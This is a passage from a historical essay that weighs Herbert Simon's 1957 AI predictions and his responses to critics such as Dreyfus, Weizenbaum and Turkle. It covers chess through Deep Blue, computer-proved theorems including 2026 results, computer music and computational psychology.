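Simon expands on these views by reprinting a letter to his daughter Barbara, who had asked him about Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had become a severe critic of his own field, most fully in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Simon begins by dividing the dispute into three sets of questions. The first concerns what AI has achieved and will achieve in imitating human thought, and the second concerns what those achievements mean for society. He regards both as factual, and says that the first, at least in principle, "ought to be answered dispassionately after looking at the facts". The third concerns how people feel about intelligent machines, and he thinks no proof can settle those questions.

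He then says the factual questions have never stayed separate because, from the 1950s on, AI aroused fear, anxiety and anger in some people, as Darwin's theory had, by threatening their sense of being unique. He lists the critics who got the most attention, starting with Mortimer Taube, an engineer who wrote an angry letter to *Science* about an article on the General Problem Solver, and then an angrier book. Bellman followed him, then the "humanistic philosopher" Dreyfus, then Weizenbaum. Simon notes that Dreyfus was the brother of Bellman's research associate.

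Simon probably has the order wrong, if he means Bellman's letter about the address. The journal received that letter in March 1958, and Simon says in chapter 14 that his group first described the General Problem Solver in public on 14 May. The order matters a little because listing Taube first makes the hostility seem to begin as a reaction to a program, when the first printed objection was to what Simon had said at a banquet.

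In his letter to Barbara, Simon says he has mostly not replied to his critics. "You don't get very far arguing with a man about his religion", he writes, and for "the Dreyfuses and Weizenbaums of the world" the issues are essentially religious. This is less of an insult from him than it may sound, since he also titles a section of chapter 14 "Missionary Efforts" and calls behaviourism "the prevailing religion" in psychology. But it doesn't answer the critics' arguments, because someone who is anxious about machines can still be right that a program has stopped improving. Dreyfus made factual claims about the progress of chess programs, machine translation and the General Problem Solver, and Simon had just said that people should answer factual questions by looking at the facts. Yet when he lists his critics in the letter, he classes Dreyfus by motive and leaves out what Dreyfus argued.

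Simon discusses Weizenbaum in more detail. He says Weizenbaum's book "vacillates" among three positions: that researchers greatly overstate what AI can do, that there is a danger of the claims coming true, and that it is immoral to try to make them true. But one person can consistently hold all three. Weizenbaum wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. Someone who believes that can still think that researchers exaggerate their results so far and that they should not pursue some of their aims. Simon adds that Weizenbaum was a refugee from the Nazis, and says he understands some of the reasons for Weizenbaum's distress but not why it was directed at computers. He sees "no point in arguing with him".

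Two years before the letter, Weizenbaum (1975) criticised Simon's method in *Partisan Review*. He discussed a passage in *The Sciences of the Artificial* where Simon suggests that an ant is a simple system whose behaviour looks complex because its surroundings are complex, and that this could be true however complicated the ant's cells are. Weizenbaum objected that scientists who deliberately simplify in this way go on to treat the simplified picture as a "complete and exhaustive" account. The objection may be unfair to Simon, who stated his simplification openly. But it is still an objection about scientific method, and a defender of the ant hypothesis could answer it by saying what the simple account leaves out and why that doesn't matter.

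In the memoir, Simon comes closest to answering his critics in a remark that Turkle quotes in her review. He writes that people who object to his describing man as simple "want somehow to retain a deep mystery at his core". He finds it "beautiful, not demeaning" to show that very simple components can produce complex behaviour. This explains why the idea appealed to him, but he is again describing what his opponents want instead of addressing the dispute, which is over whether the simple account is adequate.

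### Turkle on Simon's confidence

Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, had written a book about computers and how people see themselves. She admired Simon's range and called him a "brilliant polymath", but thought he "barely acknowledges the four decades of controversy" around AI and dismisses most of it as romantic resistance. She took the chess prediction from the 1957 paper rather than the memoir, and observed that the world chess champion was still human. Making computers play chess had also turned out to be easier than making them recognise everyday objects.

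"Barely acknowledges" is a little harsh for a book with a chapter on controversy, but she is nearly right about the philosophical critics of AI. Much of the chapter is about public administration and economics, where Simon sets out his opponents' positions and his replies. Dreyfus appears only in a joke in chapter 14 and on a list in the letter.

Turkle thought Simon believed his large claims. In her view, his impatience with sceptics had always helped to start and protect a new discipline, and he left the caveats to others. She suggested that founders of scientific revolutions often do better if they look at their creations "with untroubled eyes". This explanation is convincing for the 1957 banquet speech, when Simon's group had one working program and few allies in psychology. It is less convincing for the memoir, because AI no longer needed that kind of protection by 1991. Simon himself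 writes that he and Newell were "fully legitimized" in both of their fields long before the end of the 1970s.

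## How accurate were the predictions, and does Simon's defence of them hold?

Simon's ten years ended on 14 November 1967. He could not show that any of the four predictions, as he had worded them in Pittsburgh, had come true by then. On some readings, the predictions about chess and mathematics came true decades later. The other two are worded so loosely that whether they came true depends on who is judging.

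| Prediction | By November 1967 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | No program came near master strength | A computer beat the champion in 1997, but none has held the title |
| Important new theorem | One result in lattice theory, with a mathematician guiding the program | 1976 or 1996 on lenient readings, 2026 on a strict one |
| Music that critics value | Simon had the private opinions of a few musicians | No clear date |
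| Most psychological theories | Few psychologists wrote programs | Partly true from the late 1970s, on a loose reading |

Simon scored himself much higher. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni*, Stewart (1994) asked him about the rosy predictions of AI researchers. "Starting with mine", Simon answered, and said that all but the chess prediction "actually took place in the following ten years". But he softened two of the predictions in retelling them. He had originally predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important new theorem and compose music of considerable aesthetic value. In the interview, this became proving a significant theorem and composing music "of aesthetic interest".

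### Chess

In the 1970s programs won several amateur tournaments, but none approached the skill of a grandmaster, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess machine. The project that finally succeeded began at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's own university, where graduate student Feng-hsiung Hsu helped develop a chess machine called ChipTest in 1985. Hsu then built Deep Thought, the first program to defeat a grandmaster, with Murray Campbell and others. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell in 1989.

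Their new machine, Deep Blue, played the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. In the New York rematch, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and they drew the next three. Deep Blue won the last game on 11 May 1997 and took the match 3½–2½. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second.

The win came almost 39 and a half years after the banquet. Simon had allowed ten years, so it took almost four times as long as he had forecast.

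Deep Blue did not become world champion, because the title was not at stake. Kasparov kept it until Vladimir Kramnik beat him in London in 2000. *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on the history of the championship, mentions a minority view that Kasparov forfeited his claim to the title by losing to the machine. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing-list post from that October, counted the prediction as arguably met, since most people recognised Kasparov as the best human player. That seems fair, because Simon's proviso about the rules suggests he was forecasting playing strength.

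### The theorem

If "discover" means thinking up the statement of a theorem, few famous proofs would qualify, whether by people or machines, because mathematicians often pose a problem long before anyone solves it. On a more generous reading, the computer only has to find the proof. The theorem has to be important on either reading.

The well-known four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, but they devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check the large number of cases it left over.

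The computer did more of the work in proving the Robbins conjecture, but the result was less important. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that they are. Sullivan thought this the closest match to Simon's prediction, but noted that the program had not discovered the statement itself. Argonne said in a press release that some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the problem, but little outside logic and algebra depended on the answer, and the Logic Theorist had worked in much the same area forty years earlier.

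In 2026 AI systems proved theorems of undisputed importance. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the AI company OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, in September. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes as one of the biggest problems in its field. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable.

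The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, but said that it invents "a completely new bizarre code". If she is right, the AI contributed an idea of its own, which the computer in 1976 did not.

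Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur, and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

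Alpöge's part was substantial, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the corresponding setting for the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For a sum of length X over the primes, for example, Claude suggested linking √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a number Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Dreyfus had treated SAM's lattice result as a success for cooperation because a mathematician had guided the program. By the same reasoning, this was a joint proof too.

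The best candidate under the strictest reading of "discover" is a result about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Since the late 1960s researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many were confident that the true limit was 2. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better. Aaronson writes in his November post (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field. People had asked the question, but the AI found both the answer and the proof. The proof came 69 years after Simon's address and 59 years after his deadline.

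By then forecasters were making the opposite mistake from Simon's, underestimating how fast AI would progress. Williams reports that shortly before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Music and psychology

When Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was subjective, Simon replied, "Not at all." He cited the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which researchers at the University of Illinois had composed with a computer. He had played recordings to several professional musicians, sensibly without identifying the music, and they told him it was aesthetically interesting. But Simon had predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. He 
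had privately asked a few musicians, not critics, and music can be interesting without having considerable aesthetic value.

The bigger problem is that a competent judge had already told him the same about the Illinois computer's music before the 1957 address. By the standard he used in 1994, the prediction was nearly true when he made it, so it forecast very little. To meet the 1957 wording, he needed critics who admired the music, and he named none. He complained in the interview that people ask of a creative program, "Yes, but can you do Mozart?" He had never promised music as good as Mozart's, but he had not said which critics would decide, or how many, so nobody can say when the prediction came true.

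Simon had predicted that by 1967 psychologists would be writing most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about such programs. He later granted that "we could quibble about the word *most*", but pointed out that the General Problem Solver was widely accepted. One program's success is weak evidence of what share of theories took that form. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that as late as 1969 no simulations of thinking were run on the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller had co-founded and which might be expected to favour Simon's approach. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance.

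Simon had little more success at Carnegie, his own university. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he and two colleagues had money for computer simulation from about 1961, but that most of the younger psychologists they tried to recruit there "did not become believers". If he could not persuade his own department, he had little chance of persuading most of psychology by 1967.

Personal computers changed this from the late 1970s, and psychologists widely came to accept that thinking is a kind of computation. Whether that fulfils the prediction depends on how one reads its clause about "qualitative statements". Simon was roughly right, though at least a decade late, if the clause covers any theory that describes memory or attention in computing terms. If the theory has to be about how an actual program behaves, he was wrong, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that the prediction failed.

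Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon on chess, writes in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that in Simon's last years connectionism was displacing the psychology he had championed. Connectionism models the mind as a network of simple linked units. Connectionists also write their theories as programs, so their success would count in favour of Simon's prediction if it is taken literally.

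### A factor of four

Simon admitted to Stewart that he had been wrong about chess, "by a factor of four", and said that it would take 40 years instead of 10. The new estimate was very accurate, as Deep Blue won three years later, about six months ahead of it. Predicting this was easier in 1994 than in 1957, because programs already played at grandmaster strength, but experts could still get it wrong. Yasser Seirawan, a leading American grandmaster, expected Kasparov to win the 1997 match "quite easily".

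Gobet recalls that after the match Simon was quick to point out that 30 years rather than 10 is a rather small error factor. Thirty years is roughly how late the prediction came true; the whole interval was nearly 40 years. This defence concerns only the date, and it is weak. If a forecaster may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, a ten-year forecast made in November 1957 covers everything from the middle of 1960 to late 1997, which is too wide a range for anyone at the banquet to have planned around. For the theorem prediction, the factor is about seven on the strictest reading.

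Simon also offered Stewart what he called an alibi. He had expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and there wasn't". In the address he had relied on the pace of research, but the only condition he attached to the chess prediction was about the rules. His own group does seem to have lost interest. George Baylor, who wrote MATER with him, recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki that he chose visual imagery for his doctorate, although he knew Simon would have preferred him to continue with chess.

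But more effort would probably not have been enough. According to IBM's history, an MIT program in 1962 evaluated 1,100 positions a second, about 180,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. Extra programmers could not have closed that gap by 1967. Simon's defence holds only if they could have made a slow machine play like a champion by choosing better which moves to examine, and nobody had managed that even by 1997.

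### Knowledge or speed?

Gobet writes that Simon was both pleased and disappointed by Deep Blue's victory, because the machine won by brute-force rather than heuristic search. Simon conceded less in print. In August 1997, he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that most of the machine's improvement since 1996 came from chess knowledge.

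Simon and Munakata noted that Deep Blue's speed had doubled between the two matches. Shortcuts left it with an average of four or five moves to consider at each half-move, so looking one half-move further ahead would have taken four or five times as much work. Doubling the speed therefore extended its search by at most half of one half-move. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a marked change in its play, especially in how it handled different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata credited this to its library of openings, its better evaluation of positions, and its ability to recognise patterns that change what a piece is worth.

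This explains the improvement well and fits IBM's list of upgrades, which includes a stronger evaluation function and more grandmaster advisers. But it does not explain how the machine got close to Kasparov's level before then. The same article says that Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes (half the rate IBM gives), while a human player almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches. Simon and Munakata also accept that its basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, went further, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying, "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". Given the upgrades, that was an exaggeration, but it describes the method more accurately than Simon's 1957 account of how machines would come to solve such problems.

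Simon's group does deserve some credit for the shortcuts. One of them, alpha-beta, abandons a move as soon as a single reply shows it is no better than a move already examined. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Newell and Simon among several people who invented it independently. However, alpha-beta always gives the same answer as a full search, whereas a rule of thumb may miss the best move. Alpha-beta reduced the computation needed for brute-force search but did not make the search resemble human thinking.

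Simon and Munakata also recommended that chess machines learn from published games and from their own analyses. In 2017, Google's AlphaZero went further, starting with only the rules and learning by playing millions of games against itself. This supports Simon's 1997 recommendation, but it is even less like his earlier plan to find out what experts do and program it into a computer.

### Forecasts as goals

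Simon defended all four predictions in 1998 in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, his email exchange with Rapaport. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He added, "Some people never seem to learn," a joke which suggests that he knew how this would sound.

If Simon meant that the predictions were right about the direction of progress, he has a good case. A digital computer had beaten the chess champion, though Dreyfus had thought significant progress in chess would need a different sort of machine. The important theorems came later. But the dates were part of the predictions. His claim about "the same reasons" is harder to accept, because it implies that the forecasts were sensible given what he knew in 1957. His group had no working chess program then, and he knew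 of none that played well, so he had too little evidence to justify a ten-year deadline.

Simon also told Stewart that AI's long disappointment was a myth that Dreyfus had started, and that the amount of published research showed the field "progressing very nicely". A count of papers shows how busy researchers are, but it doesn't refute Dreyfus's complaint that their programs had stopped getting closer to the goal.

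Hans Berliner recalled that when he and Simon discussed the chess forecast in later years, Simon always said such predictions were important for science because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. This defence does not require the predictions to be true. But Simon's forecasts had a deadline, unlike Leonardo's drawings, and in 1957 he presented them as estimates based on evidence, which makes them harder to defend later as encouragement.

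There is little sign that the chess forecast motivated Berliner, who had laughed at it. By his own account, Greenblatt's program encouraged him to write one. Simon did help him later, suggesting when they met in 1967 that he visit Carnegie Mellon. Berliner enrolled there in 1969 and later built HITECH, a top chess machine that Gobet cites as the best example of Simon's ideas about pattern recognition at work. But Simon could have recruited him without having predicted a champion by 1967. The argument about goals also conflicts with the alibi Simon gave Stewart, since a forecast that galvanized the field should have produced the increase in effort that he said never came.
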